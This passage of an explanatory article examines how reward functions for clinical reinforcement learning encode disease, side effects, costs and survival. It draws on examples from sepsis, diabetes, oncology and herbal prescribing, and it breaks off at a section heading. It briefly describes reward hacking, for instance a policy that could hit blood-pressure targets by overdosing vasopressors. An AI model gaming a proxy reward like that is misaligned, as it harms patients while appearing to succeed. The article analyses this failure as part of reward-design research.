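# Reward functions for clinical treatment-planning AI: representing disease, harms and costs

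## What is a reward function in treatment planning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions that maximise a total score. The reward function is the rule that produces the score. In treatment planning, the decisions are medical ones, such as which drug to give, at what dose and when to stop, and the reward function assigns a number to each step of a patient's care. The program searches for the way of treating patients that produces the highest total. If its designers want fewer symptoms, longer lives or lower costs, they have to include those goals in the reward function or impose separate constraints on the program.

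Researchers have tried the approach on sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), mechanical ventilation, anaesthesia, epilepsy, cancer and blood sugar control, among other problems. Most of this work has used only databases of old records. Zhao (2026) reviews the field in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* and finds many learned treatment rules but little evidence that using them improves care.

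### Treatment as a sequence of decisions

A doctor treating sepsis has to decide whether and when to start antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a ventilator and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and then keep adjusting them. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that each choice affects both the patient's later health and which treatments the doctor can still use.

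Treatment planning is usually written as a Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) defines formally. A *state* is what the record contains about the patient at one moment, and an *action* is the treatment chosen then. The patient moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the system receives a reward. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. "Markov" means that the current state is assumed to contain everything in the patient's history that affects what happens next. If a designer leaves yesterday's collapse in blood pressure out of the state, the model cannot take it into account.

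For example, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, divided 1,118 intensive-care admissions for covid-19 in the Netherlands into one-hour steps. The state combined ventilator readings, medication, laboratory results and clinical scores. The actions set the ventilator pressure that stops the lungs collapsing between breaths and the fraction of oxygen in the gas. Part of the reward came during the stay, for better gas exchange. The rest came at the end and depended on survival, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital.

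The program maximises the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over a course of care, usually with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A penalty of −100 for a death twenty steps away counts as about −12 now if γ = 0.9, and about −82 if γ = 0.99. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) remarks that a discount factor of 0.99 penalises late deaths almost as much as early ones.

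How much a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the weight of later outcomes depends on the length of a step. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* also uses 0.99, for the same reason, but with a decision every two hours. A week then has 84 steps, and 0.99 to the power of 84 is about 0.43, so a death a week away counts for less than half as much as a death now. Choosing a discount factor therefore involves a judgment about how much a patient's future matters.

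Because the goal is to maximize the whole return, a policy can choose a treatment that makes a patient worse for a month but better over the year. A policy based only on the immediate reward would rarely choose chemotherapy. Many algorithms estimate, for each state and action, the immediate reward plus the discounted return that would follow.

### Predicting an outcome and choosing a treatment

Much of the AI already in medicine classifies or predicts rather than plans treatment. A diagnostic model labels a scan, and a risk model estimates the chance of death within six months. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, describe the contrast as one between "what will happen" and "what should be done". Even a very good answer to the first question does not settle the second.

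*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to use less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. The model correctly predicts worse survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore treats the patients who gain nothing from it and turns away those who would have benefited. The patients turned away die sooner, and the model then separates the two groups even better than before.

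A more accurate predictor would not solve the hospital's problem, as an algebraic example in *2-Step Agent* (2026) shows. Let a patient's outcome be X + N × A plus noise, where X is baseline health, A is the amount of treatment relative to some reference dose, and N is the effect of one unit. If past treatment averaged +1 and N is +1, the expected outcome is X + 1. It is also X + 1 if past treatment averaged −1 and N is −1. The same perfectly calibrated predictor fits both cases, even though more treatment helps in the first and harms in the second.

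To choose a treatment, a program has to estimate what each option does and rank the results. It ranks them using a reward function that somebody has to write.

### Medicine keeps no score

In chess or Go, the rules determine who won, and a program can train directly on that result. Patient records contain blood pressures, bills and sometimes a date of death, but someone has to decide what each is worth before it can serve as a score. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue in their 2025 position paper *Reward the Reward Designer* that this makes reward design "the bottleneck" for reinforcement learning on clinical data recorded over time, and that researchers should benchmark reward functions and publish them as contributions in their own right. They seem right, at least about where the hard choices are. Zhao finds a defect in each of the obvious candidates for a reward. Death matters but is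 a sparse signal, length of stay can reward sending people home too early, and adherence to a treatment is worth little if the treatment doesn't help.

Newer systems built on language models have the same difficulty. In *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) trained a model to request facts from a patient's record and then recommend a first treatment. A program can't check a cancer plan exactly, as it can a proof or code, because several plans may be defensible for the same patient. Instead, a separate judge model gives 0 to 5 points each for the information gathered, the treatment and the reasoning, using the documented decision of the patient's oncologist as a reference. The reward is the total divided by 15, minus 0.2 if the model makes a malformed request and minus 0.4 if it never reaches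 a recommendation.

This is a sensible design, but the score measures closeness to what one oncologist did and wrote down. Whether the patient fared well does not enter it. And adding the parts together loses information: 5 for information-gathering and 1 for treatment earns as much as 1 and 5, though a patient would care a great deal about the difference. (Chen and colleagues also tested a training method that keeps the three parts separate for longer, for roughly this reason.)

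Reward functions rest on an assumption called the reward hypothesis. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in their lecture *Reinforcement Learning*, present it as the idea that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's implicit assumptions and proposes to relax it. This doubt has practical importance in medicine, where the single number has to combine survival, nausea and money.

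### Learning from records

A reward function ranks results, but the program still has to find out what each treatment does. Reinforcement learning ordinarily does this by trial and error. That is harmless in a game, but a program that tested unusual doses on septic patients would kill some of them. Live experiments are acceptable in a few low-risk settings, such as phone messages that encourage exercise. For drugs and ventilators, researchers mostly use *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the program learns a policy from past patient records without trying new treatments on patients.

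The records contain only what clinicians chose to do, and they had reasons for their choices. Severely ill patients may get fluids earlier than others and still die more often, as Gottesman and colleagues note, so a careless analysis would conclude that early fluids are harmful. This problem, called confounding, gets worse with long sequences of decisions.

Gaps in the records can also lead a program to learn a bad policy. Riachi and colleagues discuss a sepsis policy that other researchers had trained with a reward based partly on the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, with higher scores being worse. The policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. A likely explanation is that doctors in the records had treated such patients aggressively, but the rewards were still low because the patients were so ill. The records held no similar patients who had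 gone untreated, so the program could not learn that withholding treatment might be worse. The same gap limits off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how a new policy would have scored.

### Rewards at the end and rewards along the way

A *terminal reward* comes only at the end of care, while an *intermediate reward* comes during care, for changes in measurements, symptoms or treatment. *medR* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, compares its method with three standard hand-made schemes. The first gives only a terminal reward, +100 for survival and −100 for death. The second scores each step by a measure of the patient's condition, such as SOFA in sepsis or kidney filtration in patients who may need dialysis. The third is a weighted mixture.

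Hardly anyone disputes the terminal reward, but it provides only one number for dozens of decisions. The program must determine which of them led to that number (the "credit assignment problem"). The reward also depends only on whether the patient survives, so a patient who goes home in a week and one who leaves after two months with ruined kidneys both receive +100.

Intermediate rewards give the program more to learn from, but they require more judgements that could be wrong. The brain injury study combines intermediate and final rewards. Each one-point rise in SOFA subtracts 0.3, each one-point fall adds 0.3, and the stay ends with +50 for survival at 28 days or −50 for death. SOFA runs from 0 to 24 and rises and falls cancel, so before discounting, SOFA changes can shift the return by at most 7.2 in either direction, while survival and death differ by 100. A larger multiplier would give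 SOFA more weight, and physiology does not determine how large it should be.

A designer can add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best, using a method that Ng and colleagues published in 1999 and Riachi and colleagues describe. The designer picks any function Φ of the patient's state, such as an estimate of the chance of survival, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. These additions cancel over a course of care, so a policy gains nothing by letting a patient deteriorate and then rescuing them. Several well-known sepsis rewards do not have this form, so their intermediate terms can change the recommended treatment as well as speed up learning.

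### Proxy rewards and the true objective

The *true objective* is what patients and clinicians want from care, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *proxy reward* is a substitute that may differ from it. Nearly every clinical reward is a proxy to some degree, often because there isn't enough data to measure the true objective. Roggeveen and colleagues wanted to improve quality of life, which health economists usually measure in quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by the quality of the patient's health). They had too little data from after discharge, so they used length of stay in intensive care instead. A short stay often means a good recovery, but it can also mean that the hospital needed the bed.

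Gottesman and colleagues give a cruder example, in which a reward based only on hitting blood pressure targets could produce a policy that meets them by overdosing patients on vasopressors. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on a proxy but does worse on the true objective than an ordinary baseline policy.

Recorded outcomes can also be proxies, though this is easier to miss. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which used a registry of 129,000 patients to study drugs that prevent blood clots after stroke, warns that a convenient clinical endpoint may reflect a patient's prognosis more than the benefit of treatment. If doctors tend to give a drug to patients with milder strokes, a reward based on patient outcomes will overstate the drug's benefit, because those patients were already likely to do better.

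### A worked example: two drugs and one weight

Even with perfect data and known drug effects, the choice of weights remains. Suppose a patient with a chronic disease can take a strong drug or a mild one, and the designers score each month of treatment like this:

monthly reward = −(severity) − w × (side effects) − 0.1 × (cost)

The weight w sets how bad a point of side effects is compared with a point of disease severity.

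| Drug | Severity | Side effects | Cost | Reward if w = 0 | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.3 | −2.3 | −3.3 |
| Mild | 3 | 0 | 1 | −3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |

The strong drug scores −1.3 − 2w and the mild drug scores −3.1, so the strong drug scores higher only when w is below 0.9. For the same patient, disease and drugs, the program recommends the strong drug at w = 0.8 and the mild one at w = 1.

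Leaving side effects out because w is contentious is the same as setting w to zero, which is about the most extreme position available. The strong drug then scores 1.8 points higher than the mild drug, and it would still score higher however sick it made the patient. Leaving out cost can also change the recommendation. At w = 0.95, the full formula favours the mild drug, but without the cost term the strong drug scores −2.9 and the mild drug −3, so the formula favours the strong drug.

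Discounting can also change the threshold. Suppose treatment lasts twelve months and the strong drug's side effects appear only in the last six. Without discounting, the strong drug scores higher when w is below 1.8. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, it scores higher until w reaches about 2.6, because later harm counts for less.

*Computational medication regimen for Parkinson's disease using reinforcement learning* describes a penalty of this form, equal to the patient's score on a standard scale of movement symptoms plus a constant c times the number of drugs. The constant c plays the same role as w. Zhao argues that researchers should treat sensitivity to such choices as a main analysis, and that if small changes in the reward produce very different policies, the study has found a problem with its specification and has not identified the best policy. If the clinicians advising on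 the two drugs put w anywhere between 0.8 and 1, the formula does not determine which one to prescribe.

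## How are disease progression and symptoms turned into numbers?

The simplest clinical rewards record only whether the patient lived. Others score failing organs, a blood measurement or a list of symptoms.

### Survival only

The best-known sepsis system, the "AI Clinician" (Komorowski et al., 2018), learned doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors from intensive-care records. Its reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022) lists it among several systems that use only a terminal reward.

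The drawback is the credit assignment problem described earlier, which is severe because the number of patient records is limited. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (Shirali, Schubert and Alaa, 2023) used the same ±100 reward on 20,912 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital, 4,917 of which ended in death within 90 days. Each record covers up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, so it contains up to 18 decisions, each a choice among 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels.

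A rough calculation shows how hard it is to judge any one treatment decision from the final reward. Suppose a particular dose raises the chance of survival by two percentage points in a certain kind of patient. That would be a large effect for four hours of treatment, and it raises the expected reward by 4. But each patient scores either +100 or −100, and at this death rate the standard deviation is about 85. To tell a difference of 4 from chance, a researcher would need about 3,600 patients on each side of the comparison. Shirali and colleagues sorted their patients into 752 states. With 25 actions, that makes 18,800 combinations, and the records contain at most about 20 examples of each on average. Real algorithms do better than this because they pool information across similar states, but pooling doesn't entirely solve the problem.

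Nanayakkara used data from 18,472 sepsis patients with about 140 hourly steps each, and only 0.07% of those steps ended in death. One program trained on a reward of +1 for leaving intensive care alive and −1 for dying. Its estimates of how well patients would do, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, had a median above 0.75 for patients in their last 24 hours of life. Few doctors would trust a program that rates dying patients so highly, but this doesn't prove that its treatment choices were bad, because a program can overrate every option and still rank them correctly. About nine in ten patients in the data survived, which probably pushed the estimates up.

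Nanayakkara's remedy keeps survival as the only goal and changes the discounting. In place of a fixed discount factor, the program uses the estimated chance that the patient survives the next hour:

value now = (1 − chance of dying this hour) × expected value of the next state under the best treatment

The value is 1 when the patient leaves intensive care and 0 at death, so at any moment it estimates the probability of surviving the stay. These values separated survivors from non-survivors much more clearly, but they depend on a second model that estimates the hourly risk of death. The recommendations of every method in the study also shifted from one training pass to the next, so Nanayakkara averaged the last three passes.

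This reward still treats all survivors alike. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward learned from discharge summaries to separate good recoveries from bad ones.

### Organ failure

Most designers who want earlier feedback in sepsis use the SOFA score, often with lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Raghu and colleagues published the most widely copied formula in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. For each step it is

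reward = −0.025 × (1 if SOFA is above 0 and has not changed, otherwise 0) − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The first term is a small penalty for a patient who stays ill without improving. The second penalises each extra point of organ failure and rewards each point of recovery. The lactate term uses the function tanh to limit any change to between −1 and 1, so that one extreme laboratory result can't outweigh all the other terms. The final reward is +15 for survival or −15 for death.

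The reward gives lactate much more weight than SOFA, the organ-failure score. A 1 mmol/L rise in lactate lowers the reward by 1.52, while a one-point rise in SOFA lowers it by 0.125. That rise in lactate therefore counts as much as 12 points of SOFA, which is half of the whole scale. A fall in lactate of about 0.06 mmol/L is enough to offset a one-point rise in SOFA. Some intensive-care doctors might defend that weighting, but it isn't easy to notice in the formula.

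Because of the squeezing, a fast rise in lactate followed by a slow fall can also increase the return. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The jump subtracts 2.0 from the return and the four falls add 6.1. Lactate is back where it started, but the return is 4.1 higher, on a scale where survival is worth 15. A policy can't produce lactate spikes at will, but a program trained on this formula will tend to assign a higher value to sudden deterioration followed by slow recovery than to steady health.

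Another variant replaces these measures with NEWS2, a British early-warning score from 0 to 20. Nurses calculate it from breathing rate, oxygen saturation, use of extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. A designer can penalise the score itself, so that every extra hour of illness lowers the total reward. Penalising only rises in the score would give the same reward for a patient who stays at 9 for a week as for one who stays at 2.

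Switching from SOFA to NEWS2 can even reverse the verdict on a treatment. Take a patient with low blood pressure who starts a small dose of noradrenaline, a vasopressor. SOFA assigns 1 point for low pressure but 3 points for needing that drug, so the score rises by 2 and the reward falls. NEWS2 ignores vasopressors and scores the pressure itself. If the systolic reading goes from 90 to 111, the score falls by 3 and the reward rises. The patient and the dose are the same in both cases. (Neither result settles whether the higher pressure helps, and treating a measurement can do harm.)

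The weight on such measures matters as much as the choice between them. Shirali and colleagues tested this in a sepsis simulator where discharge scored +100 and death −100, with extra rewards for normal vital signs. When they raised the weight on the vital signs from 0.1 to 1, the average return on the main goal fell from 2 to −8, which was worse than the result for a program trained without the vital-sign rewards. They also warn that a reward consisting only of the SOFA score may introduce bias, citing a study of how accurately the score predicts death in patients of different races.

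### Adding hints without changing the goal

The method from 1999 described in the previous section, called potential-based shaping, avoids the lactate problem. As a reminder, the term it adds at each step, for a "potential" Φ, is

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that this leaves the best policies unchanged takes a few lines. Over a course of care with three steps, the discounted additions are

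[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets Φ to zero at the end of care, whatever the outcome, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This term depends on how ill the patient was on arrival, which no policy can change, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

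For example, let Φ be minus the SOFA score and ignore discounting. One patient arrives with a score of 8, worsens to 12, improves to 6 and goes home. The additions are −4, +6 and +6, which total 8. Another arrives at 8, improves to 7, worsens to 9 and dies. The additions are +1, −2 and +9, which also total 8. Without the final +9, the two totals would differ. A bonus at the moment of death looks perverse, but the main penalty for death still applies in full.

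Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment. In the formula of Raghu and colleagues, neither the penalty for an unchanged score nor the squeezed lactate term is a difference in potential. The SOFA term comes close, but no final term cancels the patient's last score, so that score affects the return.

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, but that reward may be wrong. If the original reward is survival at 90 days, no potential will make kidney function count in its own right. A designer who thinks organ failure is bad in itself should include it in the main reward, with a weight that someone is prepared to defend, because a penalty added through shaping will cancel out. The guarantee also applies only to the exact optimum. With a few thousand records and an approximate algorithm,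 two different potentials may still lead to two different policies.

### Using measurements only to rule treatments out

Shirali and colleagues propose a different, two-stage method for using noisy measurements. They suspected that SOFA and lactate might be too unreliable to identify the best treatment but good enough to identify poor ones.

In the first stage, the program learns a separate value for each of five rewards: survival, and the change in SOFA and in lactate over one step and over two. It then draws many random sets of weights for combining these values and, for each set, picks an action that scores well. For each state, it removes the actions that it almost never picks under any of the sets. In the second stage, the program chooses only among the remaining actions and learns from the ±100 reward for survival alone.

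The first stage can greatly shorten the list. The table shows, for three settings, how often the doctor's actual choice was still available.

| Pruning | Actions left out of 25 | Doctor's choice still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 19.7 | 95% |
| Moderate | 11.6 | 83% |
| Strict | 4.1 | 49% |

The strict version had the highest return estimated from past records, at 66, compared with 52 for the doctors and 35 for the best version of a standard offline method. But the standard errors are large, and the strict version's, at 19, is larger than its lead over the doctors. The simulator gives better evidence. The method beat training on survival alone there, and its results stayed stable when the researchers changed the weights on the vital signs.

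Pruning has no guarantee like the shaping theorem's. If the first stage drops the best treatment, the second can't recover it. Shirali and colleagues report that the method mostly removed extreme doses and "incoherent decisions", such as giving little fluid with a lot of vasopressor. That example is debatable because CLOVERS, a large American trial published in 2023, compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with a more generous fluid strategy, and mortality was similar. Shirali and colleagues' records end in 2012, and pruning based on old records may rule out newer practice.

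### Blood glucose

Feedback is far better in type 1 diabetes, where a sensor measures glucose every five minutes and doctors broadly agree on a target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. The difficulty is deciding how much worse a low reading is than a high one, because very low glucose can kill within hours, while high glucose does most of its damage over years.

Plain distance from the target won't do. As Yamagata, O'Kane and colleagues (2020) explain in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control*, a rise from 180 to 250 looks more than three times as large as a fall from 70 to 50, though the two carry similar risk. Researchers therefore use curves that stretch the low end of the scale. The two standard ones take their names from Kovatchev and Magni. With glucose g in mg/dL, they are

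Kovatchev risk = 10 × (1.509 × ((ln g)^1.084 − 5.381))²

Magni risk = 10 × (3.35506 × ((ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

The reward is usually the negative of the risk. The formulas give quite different scores, even though they look like the same curve with different constants.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5 | 50.3 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 22.3 |
| 113 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 139 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
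| 180 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 250 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
| 400 | 57.0 | 50.3 |

Kovatchev's curve penalizes a glucose reading of 50 mg/dL as much as one of 250, while Magni's penalizes it as much as one of 400. Under Magni's curve, an hour at 50 adds the same penalty as more than three hours at 250. The penalty is lowest at about 113 on Kovatchev's curve and 139 on Magni's. A controller trained on Magni's curve will keep patients further from dangerous lows but let their glucose run higher all day, so choosing a curve is a medical decision.

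### Misprinted formulas

Published versions of these formulas can differ, so they are worth checking before use. Yamagata and colleagues print the Kovatchev curve with 15.09 in front of the squared bracket, where the constants above give 22.77. With their version, the risk at a glucose of 50 mg/dL is 14.9 instead of 22.5. This difference is harmless if the curve is the whole reward, because multiplying everything by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, but it matters if the designer adds a fixed penalty for something else.

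Misreading the brackets can cause a larger error. Papers often print (ln g)^1.084 as ln(g)^1.084, which a programmer could read as ln(g^1.084). The risks at readings of 50 and 250 then become 29.6 and 8.3, although the curve is meant to score them alike.

Errors in units are even worse. *Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, 2025) prints the Magni formula with the right constants but gives glucose in mmol/L rather than mg/dL. With that unit, glucose levels equivalent to 50, 100 and 250 mg/dL have risks of about 870, 560 and 270. The risk falls as glucose rises across the whole range a patient is likely to reach, so a program that used the printed unit would learn to raise glucose.

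*Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2023) has the strangest reward. As printed, it is about −99 at a blood glucose of 54 mg/dL and 0 at 53, so a patient's fall into a more dangerous low would count as a huge improvement. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the pieces of the formula would join smoothly if two of the coefficients were a hundred times smaller. A few worked values printed beside each formula would have exposed all of these problems.

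### Which glucose reward works best?

Researchers have also built glucose rewards by trial and error. In *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) tried four reward functions on a simulated average adult who received insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. All four functions gave +1 for readings from 90 to 140 and +0.1 for the rest of the target range. They differed only in their penalties for readings outside the target range.

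| Scheme | Below 30 or above 300 | 30 to 70 | 180 to 300 | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −1 | −1 | 75% |
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 88% |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5, sloping to −1 | −0.5, sloping to −1 | 86% |
| 4 | −1 | −0.6, sloping to −1 | −0.4, sloping to −1 | 93% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they include the useful and surprising finding that the largest penalties gave the worst control. Zhu and colleagues had reduced the penalties to make training more stable, a reason unrelated to how harmful a reading of 30 is to a patient. The size of a penalty therefore affects both how well the algorithm learns and what it is trained to achieve. The comparison reports only time in range, so we can't tell whether the winning scheme caused more lows than the others. The 93% also slightly overstates how well the method works. When they later tested the two-hormone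 controller on ten virtual adults, with more realistic variation in meals, it averaged 85.6%.

If time in range is the goal, the obvious reward is 1 inside the range and 0 outside. Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023) tried this in *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, using data from real users of a commercial insulin system. The resulting program sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals, because readings of 190 and 350 both score 0 and the program earns no reward for lowering glucose until it falls below 180.

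Beolet and colleagues also checked how well several rewards tracked clinical measures by comparing each patient's total daily reward with time in range and time below range. The Magni reward was one of the two that tracked them worst. This counts against the Magni reward only if time in range is the right measure, and time in range treats glucose readings of 75 and 120 mg/dL as equally good. The test takes little work and doesn't require treating any more patients.

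Six years after the four-scheme test, reward design for type 1 diabetes still "lacks standardization", according to *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026). *GUIDE* proposes its own design, which subtracts 7 points for each mg/dL below 70 and 2 for each mg/dL above 180. Readings of 50 and 250 both score −140, so the design agrees with Kovatchev on that comparison. The full reward adds rules about meals, insulin timing, sleep and repeated advice, some with coefficients in the hundreds or thousands.

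*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) combines Kovatchev's curve with a large fixed penalty for very low glucose. If the next reading is 39 mg/dL or lower, the reward is −15,000. Otherwise it is 10 × (100 − risk), which reaches 1,000 at the ideal glucose level. At 40 mg/dL, which is still an emergency, the reward is about +636. Sarkar calls the penalty catastrophic, but the controller acts every five minutes, so 75 minutes of ideal glucose (15 steps) would offset it. If the simulation stops when the penalty applies, the real penalty is larger because the controller also loses all later rewards.

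In the reported results, severe failures (glucose below 40 or above 600) were still more common with the penalty than under the ordinary clinical controller. Among virtual adults, the rate was 0.35% for the clinical controller, 2.79% for the reinforcement learning program and 1.6% for the better of two language models trained to imitate it. The clinical controller had an advantage because it received information about meals and the others did not. The origin of the data is also unclear, since a note to the table describes them as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics". In addition to the reward, Sarkar uses a separate set of fixed safety rules that check each dose and can block it.

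### Symptoms

Many chronic diseases have no single number like glucose. Designers can reward milestones, such as avoiding a complication, or try to score how the patient feels.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *PrescDRL*, took the second route in about the simplest way possible. Their system plans herbal prescriptions for people with diabetes, using records from a hospital of traditional Chinese medicine. The reward at each visit is

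a × (number of symptoms before − number of symptoms after) + b × (overlap with the doctor's prescription)

The overlap is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across the two prescriptions. If each contains ten herbs and six are the same, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. This part of the reward measures imitation and is not directly connected to whether the patient improved.

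The symptom part was meant to weight each symptom, but Yang and colleagues found the weights hard to define and set them all to 1. Swollen legs therefore count the same as a dark tongue. Each symptom is either present or absent, so an improvement from crippling to mild exhaustion adds no reward. If a doctor forgets to record a symptom at the next visit, it counts as cured. The formula also omits blood glucose, although people with diabetes can feel well while high glucose damages their eyes and kidneys.

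Over a whole course of treatment, the better version of the program scored 7.18 on this reward, against 1.42 for the doctors. But the program had been trained to maximise that score, and the patients were simulated. To predict what a prescription would do, the simulator found the most similar recorded patient who had received the same type of prescription and copied that patient's next set of symptoms. The program's courses of treatment were also longer than the doctors', which gave it more visits in which to collect reward. The result shows that the program learned to score well on its reward function, but not whether real patients would feel better.

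Equal weights are a reasonable first attempt when nothing better exists, but better scales exist for many conditions. The Parkinson's reward in the previous section used a standard scale of movement symptoms, on which an examiner grades each sign by severity. On the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, patients rate how often each problem has bothered them from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more usually indicates clinically significant depression. Researchers have tested whether such scales give stable answers and agree with clinical assessments, but nobody has done so for a count of whatever appears in a doctor's notes.

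A designer can still choose a good scale and use it badly. In the lifestyle study, Tang used the PHQ-9 depression score but reduced the total to a yes or no. The model then lists depression among the *actions*, alongside diet and exercise, even though a doctor cannot prescribe the absence of depression. The reward contains only glucose risk, so a plan that left patients depressed would receive no penalty for it.

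Validated scales also require judgement. A fall from 20 to 15 on the PHQ-9 earns the same reward as a fall from 10 to 5, though patients may not value the two equally. The scale also gives its items equal weight, even though one covers thoughts of death or self-harm and another covers appetite. Missing answers are another problem with patient reports. People who feel worst may be the least likely to fill in a form, and if the program skips those visits, it will learn mostly from patients who were well enough to reply.

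## How are a treatment's harms weighed against its benefits?

A symptom score shows how ill a patient is, but the treatment may be causing some of the symptoms. Chemotherapy shrinks tumours but also damages bone marrow, and insulin can push glucose too low. A designer who scores benefit and harm separately still has to decide how to combine the two numbers. Researchers have tried adding them, multiplying them and capping the harm. Some prefer to keep the numbers separate and let the doctor and patient choose.

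### Weighted sums

Adding is the usual method. Eckardt, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology*, describe cancer programs that earn rewards for tumour response and penalties for toxic effects, mostly in simulated patients. A typical chemotherapy reward could look like this:

reward = −a × (tumour growth) − b × (weight loss) − c × (side effects) − d × (1 if the patient dies, otherwise 0)

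The ratios between the weights a, b, c and d determine how much of one outcome the program will trade for another. If a centimetre of tumour counts for 5 and a death for 100, the program will accept up to five extra percentage points of risk of death to shrink the tumour by one more centimetre. Few oncologists would agree to that trade if asked directly, but it is easy to miss when the two weights are in separate terms. The terms can also count the same problem more than once. Chemotherapy and advancing cancer both make people lose weight, so a patient who can't eat may lose points under several terms.

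Designers mostly choose the weights by judgement. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (Shiranthika, 2021) scores side effects with values that a hospital designed. The reward in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* has seven weights that add up to 1, which leaves six to choose or infer from what clinicians do.

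A small cancer model shows how much depends on these choices. Maass and Kim (2017), in *A Markov decision process approach to optimizing cancer therapy using multiple modalities*, give each simulated patient a tumour score and a side-effect score. Both run from 0 to 10, and a 10 on either means death. In each of three periods the program picks a strong treatment (usable only once), a milder treatment or surveillance. Each choice can move each score by at most one point:

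| Choice | Effect on tumour score | Effect on side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong treatment | 70% chance of falling | 60% chance of rising |
| Milder treatment | 60% chance of falling | 40% chance of rising |
| Surveillance | 70% chance of rising | 60% chance of falling |

The reward comes at the end:

reward = c × (100 − side effects²) + (1 − c) × (100 − tumour²)

Take a patient in the last period with a side-effect score of 5 and a tumour score of 7, who hasn't yet had the strong treatment. The expected change in the reward under each choice is:

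| Weight on side effects (c) | Strong | Milder | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | **+3.87** | +3.73 | −5.20 |
| 1/2 | +1.25 | **+1.70** | −2.55 |
| 2/3 | −1.37 | −0.33 | **+0.10** |

These are the three weights that Maass and Kim tried, and each leads to a different treatment for the same patient.

The shape of the curves also affects which treatment scores higher. Squaring the scores makes an improvement worth more to a very sick patient, so going from 10 to 9 earns 19 points before weighting, while going from 1 to 0 earns only 1. For a patient with a side-effect score of 3 and a tumour score of 7, with c set to 1/2, the milder treatment wins by 2.50 to 2.45 if the scores are squared. If they are cubed and rescaled so that the best score is still 100, the strong treatment wins by 3.34 to 3.07. Maass and Kim chose the weights and curves to match clinical intuition, and they suggest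 that patients' preferences could eventually replace them.

The treatment plan can also change depending on when the reward function counts harm. One test kept the final reward and added a reward for low side effects after every period. The program then recommended more surveillance and saved the strong treatment for the last period.

The main weakness of a sum is that a good score on one term can make up for a disastrous score on another. In this model, a patient who dies of side effects with the tumour in remission scores 10 for side effects and 0 for the tumour. With equal weights, that outcome earns 50 points out of 100, while a living patient with 8 on both scales earns only 36. A separate penalty for death would fix this case, but someone would have to decide how large it should be.

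### Products and thresholds

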